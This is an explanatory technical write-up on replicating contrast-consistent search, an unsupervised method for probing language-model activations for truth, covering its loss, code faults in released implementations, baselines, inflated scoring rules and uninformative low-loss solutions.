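# Replicating contrast-consistent search: random seeds, uninformative solutions, and results across models, layers and prompts

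## How contrast-consistent search works and what its authors reported

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for telling true answers from false ones using a language model's internal state, without labelled examples. It uses the vectors that the model computes while processing a question together with a proposed answer, rather than the text that the model produces. A small classifier turns those vectors into probabilities. Its only training signal is the logical constraint that the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" should add up to one, because they can't both be the right answer to the same question.

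Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search in December 2022 in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, and presented it in 2023 as a poster at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They worried that a model's output is a poor guide to the truth. Training a model to imitate human writing can lead it to repeat human misconceptions, and training it to please human raters can produce errors that the raters fail to spot. Labelled data doesn't help much with questions that people can't answer reliably, so they wanted a method that needs neither labels nor model outputs.

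Other researchers have since re-run CCS on other models and data, with mixed results. Accuracy can change with the random initialization, the model, the layer and the wording of the question, and some probes reach a low training loss but are useless for telling true from false.

### Activations, probes and kinds of model

Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. Each token starts out as a vector of hundreds to thousands of numbers, and each of the model's layers then updates that vector using the surrounding tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Current models have from a dozen to more than a hundred layers, so even a short question produces many activations, and anyone running CCS has to choose which ones to read.

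A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations without changing the model. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and converts it into a prediction. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) applied the name "probes" to such classifiers and used them to measure how well the features at a given layer separate the classes. Ordinary probes need labelled training data. High accuracy shows that a property can be decoded from the activations, but it doesn't show that the model uses that property, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. This limitation also applies to CCS probes.

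Three kinds of model appear in this literature. Encoder-only models, such as BERT, process text in both directions and are mostly used for classification. Encoder-decoder models, such as T5, process the input in both directions and then generate an output one token at a time. Decoder-only models, also called autoregressive models, process text strictly left to right, and include the GPT models. In a decoder-only model, the question's tokens come before the answer, so their activations can't contain any information about which answer follows. CCS therefore needs activations from the answer or the tokens after it.

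### From a question to a pair of vectors

A contrast pair consists of two texts that give mutually exclusive answers to the same question. For example, the question "Are cats mammals?" is written once followed by "Yes" and once followed by "No". One text is true and the other is false, and the method does not require knowing which. Other pairs of answers also work. For the film review "I loved this movie.", one text ends in "positive" and the other in "negative".

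Burns and colleagues next run both texts through the model and record an activation vector for each, by default at the last token. The vector is $\phi^+$ for the Yes version and $\phi^-$ for the No version. To read the encoder of an encoder-decoder model, they put the question and the answer into the encoder together and leave the decoder empty. If the encoder received only the question, its two vectors would be identical. To read the decoder, they give the question to the encoder and the answer to the decoder.

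There is an obvious trap here. The two vectors differ because one text is true and the other false, but they also differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A classifier that merely detected the word "Yes" would give beautifully opposite probabilities for every single pair, while being no use whatsoever for answering questions. The authors' remedy is centring. They average the activations of all the Yes versions, giving $\mu^+$, average those of all the No versions, giving $\mu^-$, and subtract each mean from its own group:

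$$\tilde\phi^+ = \phi^+ - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi^- = \phi^- - \mu^-$$

Both groups now have a mean of zero, so they no longer form two separate clusters. This removes only what the Yes endings share across all questions. When the data contain several prompt templates, the authors centre each template separately.

They also rescale the vectors, dividing by the average length of the activations in the group "times $\sqrt{d}$", where $d$ is the number of entries in an activation. This wording is ambiguous because $\sqrt{d}$ could be part of the divisor or could multiply the result. The two readings differ by a factor of $d$, which can be in the thousands, so a replicator should state which one they used. The authors describe scaling as less essential than centring.

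### The loss, with one pair worked by hand

The probe converts a centred activation into a probability that the text is true:

$$p(\tilde\phi) = \sigma(\theta^\top\tilde\phi + b)$$

Here $\theta$ is the vector of weights, $b$ is a single number called the bias, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Write $p^+$ for the probability of the Yes version and $p^-$ for that of the No version. The loss for one pair has two parts:

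$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The CCS loss is the sum of two terms, averaged over all contrast pairs. The consistency term penalizes a pair whose probabilities don't sum to one, and the confidence term penalizes a pair in which neither probability is near zero.

Suppose that the probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the No version a probability of 0.2. The sum is 1.1, which misses one by 0.1, so the consistency term is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The smaller of the two probabilities is 0.2, so the confidence term is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The loss for this pair is 0.05. Some other cases, for comparison:

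| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The row with 0.5 twice shows why the confidence term is needed. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text is useless, but it is perfectly consistent and so minimizes the consistency term. The confidence term isn't enough by itself either, because a probe that calls every text false would minimize it, as the row with two zeros shows.

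### Turning probabilities into answers

After training, $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ are two estimates of the same thing, the probability that the answer is "Yes". They rarely agree exactly, so the authors take the average:

$$\tilde p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p^+ + (1 - p^-)\right)$$

For the cat question this gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85$. That is above 0.5, so the prediction is "Yes".

The average is above 0.5 exactly when $p^+$ is larger than $p^-$. Since the sigmoid always rises, that happens exactly when $\theta^\top(\tilde\phi^+ - \tilde\phi^-)$ is positive. The bias cancels out, and the length of the weight vector doesn't affect the sign, so doubling every weight makes the probabilities more extreme but changes none of the answers. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, also note that the magnitude of the weights is unimportant for accuracy. Because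 only the vector's direction affects the answers, people comparing two CCS probes usually measure the angle between them.

All of this assumes that a high probability means "true", but the loss doesn't guarantee that. Reversing the sign of every weight and of the bias changes the cat probabilities to 0.1 and 0.8. The loss is then 0.02, slightly lower than before, and the averaged prediction drops to 0.15, which means "No". The two probes split the questions into the same two groups, but with the "Yes" and "No" labels swapped.

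Burns and colleagues try both ways of labelling the groups on each test set and report the higher accuracy. This uses labels only to make one binary choice, but it means that a reported accuracy can never fall below 50%. They also describe a way to make this choice without labels. If two statements fall in different groups, one is true and the other is false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement, and the group it falls in is the false one. This works in principle for a model that can handle conjunctions, but the published accuracies don't rely on it.

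### The training recipe

Put together, the authors' procedure runs as follows.

1. Write each question with both answers, using one or more prompt templates.
2. Run every text through the fixed model and store the last token's activation at the chosen layer.
3. Centre the Yes versions and the No versions separately, for each template, and rescale them.
4. Append a 1 to every vector, so that the bias becomes one more weight, and draw random starting weights with a total length of one.
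5. Minimize the average loss with AdamW, a standard gradient-based optimizer, at a learning rate of 0.01 for 1,000 epochs.
6. Repeat the training from ten random starts and keep the run with the lowest loss.
7. Answer new questions with the averaged prediction.

Keeping the run with the lowest loss requires no labels, whereas picking the most accurate of the ten runs would introduce supervision. This selection rule only makes sense if a lower loss tends to go with a better probe. Training takes little computation because, once the activations are saved, the optimizer adjusts only $d + 1$ parameters.

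### CRC-TPC, a baseline without a training loop

The same paper contains a simpler method, contrastive representation clustering by top principal component (CRC-TPC), which later work uses as a baseline. CRC-TPC starts from the same centred activations and computes the difference $\tilde\phi^+ - \tilde\phi^-$ for each pair. It then finds the top principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most, and splits the questions into two groups by the sign of their projection on it.

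CRC-TPC and CCS both end up classifying a pair by the sign of a projected difference, and they differ only in how they choose the direction. CRC-TPC has no loss to minimize and no random start, but like CCS, it doesn't identify which group is "Yes". It assumes that truth is what varies most between the two halves of a pair. When something else varies more, the top component will follow that instead.

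### The 2022 experiments

Burns and colleagues tested six models: two encoder-only (RoBERTa and DeBERTa), three encoder-decoder (T5, UnifiedQA and T0) and one decoder-only (GPT-J). They used the last token's hidden state at the last layer. For the encoder-decoder models, they tried both the encoder and the decoder and used whichever generally gave the lower loss, which was the decoder for T0 and the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA.

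The ten datasets cover sentiment (IMDB and Amazon reviews), topic (AG News and DBpedia), inference from a passage (RTE and QNLI), choosing a plausible cause or story ending (COPA and Story Cloze), yes-no questions (BoolQ) and physical common sense (PIQA). The authors turned each one into a choice between two answers. For the topic datasets, they paired the correct topic with a randomly chosen wrong one. They drew 1,000 examples per dataset, or 500 for the smaller COPA, balanced the labels, and split the examples 60/40 into training and test sets. They report using 8 to 13 prompt templates per dataset, nine on average, though they list only five for QNLI.

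The most important comparison is with zero-shot prompting, where you ask the model a question and take the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. Models often lean towards one answer regardless of the question, so the authors also ran a calibrated version, which shifts the decision threshold until half of the predictions fall on each answer. This correction is sensible for test data with balanced labels, and it makes the baseline considerably harder to beat. RoBERTa and DeBERTa can't easily do zero-shot classification, so the authors first fine-tuned both on a separate inference dataset and ran CCS on the same fine-tuned versions. They also trained a logistic-regression probe with labels on the same activations, as a supervised ceiling.

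| Method | Labels in training? | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | No | 62.8% |
| Calibrated zero-shot | No | 67.2% |
| CRC-TPC | No | 70.1% |
| CCS | No | 71.2% |
| Supervised ceiling | Yes | 83.7% |

CCS reached 71.2% accuracy without any training labels, a meaningful improvement over the 50% expected from random guessing. It beat calibrated prompting by four points but CRC-TPC by only 1.1 points, so most of its accuracy is available from one principal component without the CCS loss. The supervised ceiling is 12.5 points above CCS, so the activations evidently contain a good deal of linearly readable information about the right answers that CCS fails to find.

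These averages cover five models. The authors left out T0 because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test examples. In their abstract, however, they report a 4% gain across six models. The averages also don't show the large differences between models. On RoBERTa, for example, calibrated prompting did better than CCS.

The authors estimate a standard error of at most about 0.8 points, based on 3,800 distinct test examples, so they call the four-point lead statistically significant. That estimate accounts for the random sampling of test questions, but not for the choice of models and datasets or the probe's random starting values, which change when somebody else runs the method.

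The paper also has some evidence that CCS probes can generalise beyond the dataset they were trained on. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, slightly better than training on each dataset separately. The transfer still used data from each new dataset, since the authors centred each one on its own activations. CCS sometimes did well even with a single contrast pair, though with high variance between datasets.

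The more ambitious claim is that CCS can find the right answer when the model's output is wrong. To test this, the authors put absurd answers before each question, such as the 1992 Olympics taking place on the moon. In UnifiedQA, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result comes from one model, because the prefix had little effect on most of the others. The authors also found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. Strange text before the question may have disrupted the model's output whether or not the text was false, in which case the experiment shows little about falsehood. They didn't test CCS on models that actively lie.

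These are all 2022 results on models of that time. According to Barolo, decoder-only models have since largely replaced encoder-decoder ones for general-purpose tasks, and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J is the only decoder-only model among the original six. Schouten and Bloem ran CCS on Llama-2-7b, a decoder-only model from 2023 that is also old by now, and used a partly different set of datasets. The 71.2% is an average over one collection of models, datasets and prompts, so a re-run on a newer model that gets 55% or 95% on a single dataset doesn't contradict it.

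## Reproducing the original result: code faults, scoring rules and baselines

If someone re-runs CCS on a new dataset and gets 65% accuracy, that could be a respectable result or no better than an untrained probe. To tell which, you need to know what code they ran, how they decided which of the probe's two groups means "Yes", and how accurate simpler methods are on the same activations.

### Faults in the released code

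Burns and colleagues released their code as a GitHub repository and as a zip file linked from it. Fabien Roger, who re-ran the experiments, found faults in both and listed them in *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*. The two releases have different bugs, so a replicator should say which one they started from. Some bugs stop the program. For example, the repository's command-line parser doesn't work, and the zip file misspells "default" in one script. Others are more dangerous because the program still runs to the end and prints an accuracy. Roger doesn't report how much each of these changes the results, but the method's equations show their possible effects.

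The repository's linear probe is missing its sigmoid, so its outputs are unbounded scores instead of probabilities. A pair with scores of 3 and −2 sums to one, so its consistency term is zero, but its confidence term is 4, the square of the smaller score. With the sigmoid, an extremely confident probe would have a loss near zero, but without it the loss pulls every pair towards scores of exactly 0 and 1, and a few pairs with unusually large activations can dominate the fit. The prediction still depends only on which score is larger, so the accuracy may look reasonable, but the loss values aren't comparable with anyone else's.

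The repository also leaves the rescaling of activations off by default, which Roger says matters a lot with even slight regularization. AdamW normally applies some through weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. If the activations are small, the probe needs large weights to produce confident probabilities, and weight decay makes large weights harder to reach. AdamW also moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, whatever the size of the gradient, so at a rate of 0.01 a weight can't change by much more than 10 in 1,000 steps. A scaling error by a factor of $d$, which is easy to make given the paper's ambiguous wording, could therefore change the probe considerably.

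Roger also found that the code rescales whole vectors by their length, whereas the paper described dividing each entry by its own standard deviation. The current version of the paper does describe scaling by average length, but Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, give the formula with standard deviations, so both variants are in circulation. Dividing everything by one number preserves the shape of the data, while dividing entry by entry makes an entry that barely varies count as much as one that varies a lot. That can rotate the top principal component, so the choice affects CRC-TPC too.

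Another fault is that the code normalizes the activations before splitting them into training and test sets, so with a 60/40 split, the test questions supply 40% of the data for each mean. No labels leak this way, but Roger calls it bad practice that could cause overfitting. In a reply to Roger, Burns played down the train/test distinction in general, because CCS is unsupervised and anyone who wants answers to new questions can add those questions to the training data. This is a fair defence of centring on unlabelled test questions, but it's still misleading to call a number "test accuracy" if the test data influenced the training set. A replicator who centres on the training questions alone should expect slightly different results.

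For GPT-J, the zip file adds a space and an end-of-sequence token after the answer, where Roger says there should be nothing. CCS reads the last token, so the probe gets the activation of the end-of-sequence token instead of the answer's. That activation can still contain information about the answer, but only if the model carries it forward from the earlier tokens. GPT-J had the lowest CCS accuracy of the six original models, at 61.7%, so anyone trying to match that number should check the added tokens first.

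The code initializes the bias as one more entry of the random unit vector, which is odd but probably harmless. The vector has 1,025 entries, so a typical entry has a magnitude of about 0.03 and the bias starts close to zero. The bias also cancels out of the predictions.

One point on Roger's list is about the paper itself. The histogram in its first figure shows the probabilities that a probe assigned to COPA questions on UnifiedQA, but the original caption didn't mention that these were training questions. Burns acknowledged the omission, and the current caption includes this detail. A re-run that plots test questions may look much messier even if nothing has gone wrong.

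### Corrected code and CCS-Lib

Roger advised people to avoid both original releases and use one of two corrected versions. One is Roger's own repository, which makes relatively few changes to the code in the zip file. The other is from EleutherAI, a non-profit group that works on open language models, and has a very different structure. Roger's version is the natural choice for reproducing the 2022 numbers because fewer code differences could explain a mismatch.

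*CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose, Roger and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that extracts activations, trains a probe on every layer, evaluates it on held-out questions and fits supervised probes for comparison. The library contains the original CCS and an "enhanced" version, which replaces the Adam optimizer with L-BFGS to speed up training and adds learnable Platt scaling to deal with the sign of the probe. Platt scaling multiplies the probe's score by a number and adds an offset, and a negative multiplier swaps "Yes" and "No". People ordinarily fit those two numbers to labelled examples, so anyone claiming a label-free result should check how the software sets them.

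A bigger problem is that the library trains VINC instead of CCS by default. Somebody who installs it and runs the example command will get a table of accuracies for VINC, which builds on CRC-TPC.

### Taking the better of two labellings

Even with correct code, a probe's sign is undetermined, so Burns and colleagues try both labellings of its two groups and keep the higher accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues use the same rule in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) and call it truth-disambiguation.

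This rule raises the score of pure guessing. Take 400 test questions, the number left by a 60/40 split of 1,000, and answer each with a coin flip. If 192 answers are right, the accuracy is 48%, but swapping the labels makes it 52%, and the rule reports 52%. The number of correct answers has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{400 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 10$, and its average distance from 200 is about 8. So the reported accuracy averages 208 out of 400, or 52%. For $n$ test questions, the general formula is approximately

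$$50\% + \frac{40}{\sqrt{n}}\ \text{percentage points.}$$

On COPA's 200 test questions, that comes to nearly 53%. About one in twenty runs of random guessing will reach 55% on 400 questions, so a reported accuracy of 54% on one dataset is weak evidence that a method beats guessing.

The inflation gets worse if the experimenter also uses labels to make other choices. The best of ten independent coin-flippers on 400 questions averages almost 55% under this rule. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports CCS accuracies that are the maximum over both directions and all layers: 67% on GSM8K (maths problems), 63% on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and 53% on Alpaca (replies to instructions). The Alpaca result is hardly distinguishable from guessing. The generous scoring doesn't undermine the paper's conclusion, because CCS was only a baseline and the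 paper's own method beat it by 10 to 28 points. But these accuracies don't show what CCS achieves without labels.

Choosing a probe's sign separately for each test set can also hide failures in transfer experiments. Suppose a probe trained on film reviews gets 20% on a different dataset because true and false examples swap sides there. If the experimenter flips the sign for that dataset, the reported accuracy is 80%, which looks like excellent generalisation. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses a stricter procedure, flipping the probe if it scores below 0.5 AUROC on a labelled validation set drawn from the source data. (AUROC is the chance that a random true example gets a higher score than a random false one.) This fixes the sign before the transfer test without using the test labels, so a probe that is reversed on the new dataset gets a low score.

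### Finding the sign with conjunctions

Burns and colleagues proposed a conjunction method for telling which group is true without using labels. If the probe puts "Cats are mammals" and "Paris is in Germany" in different groups, joining them with "and" should give a false statement, and joining them with "or" a true one. You build these compound statements, turn them into contrast pairs, and take the group that collects the "and" statements as the false one. The probe could put a single compound in the wrong group, so in practice you would take a vote over many.

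The vote only determines which end of a direction is labelled "true". If the probe has split the questions by something other than truth, such as topic, it will still sort the compounds into those groups, and the procedure will still label one group "true".

Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023) tried the idea in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* and report that conjunctive logic made CCS fully unsupervised. Burns was more doubtful, suspecting that the open-source models of the time handled "and" and "or" too badly for even a linear probe to get high accuracy on such sentences.

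Later results suggest that this worry is out of date for larger models. *CCS on compound sentences* used TruthfulQA answers and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, two decoder-only models. A supervised probe reached 97% on conjunctions in both, so the information is present in the models. CCS probes trained on simple statements scored 75% on conjunctions in both models, about the same as on simple statements. On disjunctions they scored only 64% and 61%, against 56% and 55% for random probes, possibly because "or" is ambiguous between "either" and "either or both". A replicator who tries the method should probably use statements joined by "and".

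I would not call that a validation, because the random probes averaged between 55% and 65%, which suggests that each test used labels to choose the sign.

If so, the 75% doesn't show that "true" lies on the same side for conjunctions as for simple statements, which the method depends on. A direct test would choose the sign by the conjunction vote and then count how often that sign matches the labels.

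### Untrained probes beat coin flips

Even the corrected coin-flip level is usually too low a baseline. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger measured the accuracy of randomly initialized CCS probes without training them. On some easy datasets they averaged 75%. Roger concluded that comparing CCS with 50% guessing is misleading, and Burns agreed that future work should include the untrained baseline.

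Burns objected to the description of CCS as only modestly better than random. Going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate fivefold, from 25% to 5%. Burns also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets.

Fry and colleagues ran a broader check on five datasets (IMDB, Amazon, BoolQ, RTE and AG News) and three models, including the decoder-only GPT-Neo. Their untrained baseline is the average accuracy of ten random weight vectors. Their PCA baseline works the same way as CRC-TPC.

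| Activations | Untrained probe | CCS | PCA on differences | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA encoder | 64% | 69% | 74% | 88% |
| UnifiedQA decoder | 63% | 83% | 75% | 91% |
| DeBERTa | 73% | 77% | 86% | 91% |
| GPT-Neo | 56% | 55% | 57% | 76% |
| Mean | 64% | 71% | 73% | 87% |

On GPT-Neo, training the probe with the CCS loss did not improve accuracy on average. In some cases training lowered it. On AG News with DeBERTa, untrained probes averaged 65%, while CCS got 50%, the lowest score the scoring rule allows. Burns's doubt was partly justified, since untrained probes scored close to chance on AG News and RTE with the UnifiedQA encoder. But they reached 81% on both review datasets with DeBERTa.

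It may seem strange that a random direction in a space with a thousand dimensions contains any information about truth. The explanation lies in how the data are built. Both halves of a contrast pair contain the same question, so subtracting one activation from the other removes most of what is specific to that question. Centring then removes what the "Yes" endings have in common. What remains for pair $i$ is roughly

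$$\tilde\phi_i^+ - \tilde\phi_i^- = t_i v + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $t_i$ is $+1$ if "Yes" is correct and $-1$ if "No" is, $v$ is the part of the difference that depends on truth, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else. A random direction picks up only a small fraction of $v$. But it also picks up only a small fraction of $\varepsilon_i$, and both shrink by about the same factor, $\sqrt d$, so their ratio survives however many dimensions there are.

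If the noise is roughly normal and spread over many dimensions, and the labels are balanced, the expected accuracy of a random direction with the better labelling is

$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan\frac{\lVert v\rVert}{s},$$

where $s^2$ is the average squared length of $\varepsilon_i$. This gives the following values:

| Share of the squared length due to truth | Expected accuracy of a random direction |
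|---|---|
| 1% | 53% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 20% | 65% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 85% |

Real activations won't follow this formula exactly, but it explains the pattern. On easy sentiment datasets, the right answer makes up a large part of the difference between the two texts, so nearly any direction classifies them well. On AG News, a supervised probe on the UnifiedQA encoder gets 95% accuracy, while untrained probes get 52%. The right answer can be read from those activations, but it contributes so little to the difference that the direction has to be chosen well.

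### Do the contrast pairs do the work?

The machine-learning researcher Scott Emmons pushed this line of thought further, arguing that the contrast pairs drive almost all of the performance of CCS and that the new loss function contributes little. The evidence is the narrow gap in the original paper between CRC-TPC (70.1%) and CCS (71.2%). A second variant, CRC-BSS, searches for a direction along which the differences form two clumps, and averages 70.2%. (Emmons quoted slightly lower figures for both, 69.2% and 69.8%, which don't match the current version of the paper.)

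Emmons also showed why the two approaches end up so close, crediting the derivation to Nora Belrose of EleutherAI. Write $s^+$ and $s^-$ for the projections of the two centred activations onto some direction. Both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(s^+ - s^-) = \mathbb{E}[(s^+)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(s^-)^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[s^+ s^-].$$

The top principal component maximizes this quantity. The two squared terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which is a form of confidence. The last term raises the total when the scores have opposite signs, which is a form of consistency. A pair scored 1 and −1 contributes 4, and a pair scored 1 and 1 contributes 0. So principal component analysis on the differences rewards much of what the CCS loss was designed to reward.

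Emmons suggested that the small remaining gap might come from the bias, which CCS has and CRC-TPC lacks. The bias could only contribute by influencing which direction the training finds, because it has no direct effect on the answers.

Fry and colleagues' PCA baseline beat CCS by an average of two points, which supports Emmons. They too concluded that CCS works because of the paired data, and that the specific loss isn't essential. Farquhar and colleagues also suggested that the consistency loss may not be very important.

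Some individual results differ much more than the averages do. On BoolQ with the UnifiedQA encoder, Fry and colleagues got 52% from CCS and 78% from PCA. With the decoder of the same model, CCS got 98% on BoolQ and PCA 87%, and on Amazon reviews CCS got 94% and PCA 77%. Similarly, in the original paper, CCS scored 77.6% with T0 and CRC-TPC only 65.3%. T0 had already been trained on these datasets, which is a good reason to distrust its zero-shot accuracy but a weaker reason to exclude it from a comparison of two probes on the same activations. Including T0 increases the lead of CCS over CRC-TPC from 1.1 points to 2.9. The CCS loss does change which direction the probe finds, and sometimes this helps a lot, but it doesn't do so reliably.

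Burns and colleagues had already made part of this case. They present the success of CRC-TPC as evidence that truth is a salient feature, and note that the technique resembles work on word vectors by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016), who found a gender direction from the differences between pairs such as "she" and "he". In a reply to Roger, Burns describes CCS as an unsupervised clustering method whose main goal is to find accurate clusters. On that view, Emmons's argument is more a reason to try the simpler algorithm first than an objection to the project.

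### The baselines to report

A replication should report the following for the same questions, prompts and activations, and should use the same scoring rule for every method whose sign is ambiguous.

| Baseline | How to get it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | $50\% + 40/\sqrt{n}$ points for $n$ test questions | Shows how much the scoring rule adds |
| Untrained probe | Mean and spread of at least ten random starts | Shows what the pairs and centring give without training |
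| CRC-TPC | Top principal component of the centred differences | Shows whether the CCS loss adds anything |
| Calibrated zero-shot | The model's own answers, balanced between the two options | Shows whether reading activations beats asking the model |
| Supervised ceiling | Logistic regression with labels | Shows how much a linear probe could find |

The results for CCS itself should include the accuracy of every seed, not just the run with the lowest loss, because Schouten and Bloem found that training doesn't reliably reach a good solution on every dataset.

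Measuring accuracy relative to the untrained probe and the supervised ceiling is more informative than reporting raw accuracy. In Fry and colleagues' averages, CCS covers 57% of the distance from 50% accuracy to the supervised ceiling, but only 31% of the distance from the untrained probe to the ceiling, compared with 41% for PCA. On the UnifiedQA decoder, CCS covers 71% of the distance from the untrained probe to the ceiling, while on GPT-Neo it scores slightly below the untrained probe.

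## Why a low loss does not guarantee an informative probe

Someone running CCS without labels can measure the loss but not the accuracy. Burns and colleagues use the loss to choose between training runs and between a model's encoder and decoder, which works only if a low loss indicates a good probe. However, a probe can have a low loss, or a low value for one of the loss's two terms, without tracking truth. Some of these uninformative solutions are easy to spot because their total loss is high, but others reach the same loss as a perfect probe.

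### Constant outputs and the 0.2 threshold

The simplest useless probe ignores its input and outputs the same probability $p$ for every text. A linear probe can do this by setting all its weights to zero, so that only the bias matters. The consistency term is then $(2p-1)^2$ and the confidence term is $p^2$, which gives

$$L(p) = (2p-1)^2 + p^2 = 5p^2 - 4p + 1.$$

A constant output of $p = 0.5$ gives a loss of 0.25. The lowest loss for a constant output is 0.2, at $p = 0.4$, where the derivative $10p - 4$ is zero. The probe can produce this output with only a bias of about −0.41. A run therefore has to end with a loss below 0.2 to do better than a constant output.

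The threshold also covers probes whose output changes from question to question but is the same for both halves of a pair. Each pair then costs $5p^2 - 4p + 1$ for its own value of $p$, which is at least 0.2. More generally, suppose the two probabilities differ by a gap $g$ and the smaller one is $q$. The pair costs $(2q + g - 1)^2 + q^2$, which is lowest at $q = 0.4(1-g)$, so the loss is at least

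$$0.2\,(1-g)^2.$$

If the loss on a pair is 0.05, the probe's two probabilities must differ by at least 0.5. If the average loss is below 0.2, the probe must give different probabilities to the two halves of at least some pairs, but the higher probability may not belong to the true half.

It may seem odd that the best constant is 0.4 instead of 0.5. The confidence term only checks for probabilities near 0, so lowering both outputs reduces it, while raising them doesn't. Farquhar and colleagues, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, see no reason for this downward bias and use a symmetric confidence term instead:

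$$L_{\text{confidence}}^{\text{sym}} = \min\{p^+,\; p^-,\; 1-p^+,\; 1-p^-\}^2.$$

| Constant output $p$ | Original loss | Symmetric loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |

The lowest loss for a constant output is still 0.2, so the same threshold works for both versions. The threshold changes if the probe has no bias, because zero weights then always give an output of 0.5 and a loss of 0.25. Schouten and Bloem use the symmetric term and a probe without a bias, so the threshold in their setup is 0.25.

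### How each term fails by itself

A probe can make the confidence term small by classifying every text as false. With zero weights and a bias of −5, it gives every text a probability of 0.7%, and the confidence term falls to about 0.00004. The full loss penalises this solution because the consistency term adds nearly 1. Leaving out the bias also prevents it, because centred activations average zero, so their weighted sums do too and can't all be strongly negative.

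The consistency term has a different uninformative solution, which is to output 0.5 for everything. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, describe two ways a linear probe can reach it. The weights can shrink to zero, or the weight vector can be at right angles to every activation in the data, which makes every weighted sum zero whatever the vector's length.

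Many directions fit the right-angle case when there are fewer activations than dimensions, a situation Schouten and colleagues call quite common. For example, 600 contrast pairs from GPT-J or Llama-2-7b, whose activations have 4,096 entries, span at most 1,198 dimensions after centring. The training data don't vary in the other 2,898 or more. To rule this case out, they require that the two scores in each pair differ by more than some minimum amount in a good solution.

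Such a probe is easy to recognize as a failure because its full loss is 0.25. The unused dimensions cause a less obvious problem in probes that otherwise work. The gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of training activations, so it has no component in those dimensions, and plain gradient descent would leave the random starting weights there unchanged. Adam rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so it can change those weights too. Activations from new questions do vary in those dimensions, and the leftover weights then add noise to the scores. This is one reason to expect different seeds to give different probes.

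### With enough dimensions, almost any labelling fits

The most serious problem arises when there are few pairs and many dimensions. Take $N$ contrast pairs and choose any answer for each question, right or wrong. To get a near-zero loss with those answers, the probe needs a score of $s_i$ for the Yes version of question $i$ and $-s_i$ for the No version, where $s_i$ is a large positive number if the chosen answer is "Yes" and a large negative number if it is "No". The two probabilities then sum to exactly 1, and the smaller is close to 0.

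With the bias set to zero, this gives $2N$ linear equations for the $d$ weights:

$$\theta^\top\tilde\phi_i^+ = s_i, \qquad \theta^\top\tilde\phi_i^- = -s_i.$$

Centring makes two of these equations redundant. The centred Yes vectors sum to zero, so their scores must also sum to zero. If the chosen $s_i$ sum to zero, the last Yes equation follows from the other $N-1$. The same is true of the No equations, leaving at most $2N-2$ independent constraints. A solution exists if $d$ is at least $2N-2$ and the activations are in general position, meaning that they have no further linear dependencies.

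Making the $s_i$ sum to zero is easy if the labelling uses both answers. For example, if 100 of the 600 questions are labelled "Yes" and 500 are labelled "No", the probe can give each "Yes" question a score of 25 and each "No" question a score of −5, for an average loss of about 0.00004. Only labellings that give every question the same answer are impossible, because scores with the same sign can't sum to zero. A bias doesn't help, since it would have to be positive for the Yes versions and negative for the No versions.

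With 600 pairs there are 1,198 constraints, far fewer than 4,096. So for each of the roughly $4 \times 10^{180}$ labellings that use both answers, some linear probe has a training loss arbitrarily close to zero. One of these labellings is the truth, and another is the truth with every answer reversed, but almost all of them have accuracy near 50%. A supervised probe could also fit any labelling in this space, but its training labels determine which one it fits, and CCS has no such labels.

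This exact-fit argument works for up to $d/2 + 1$ pairs, which is 2,049 for activations with 4,096 entries and 513 for activations with 1,024. The true limit is probably higher, because a near-zero loss requires only large scores with the right signs, not exact values. The usual 600 training pairs may therefore be too few to prevent such a fit, even for UnifiedQA's 1,024 dimensions.

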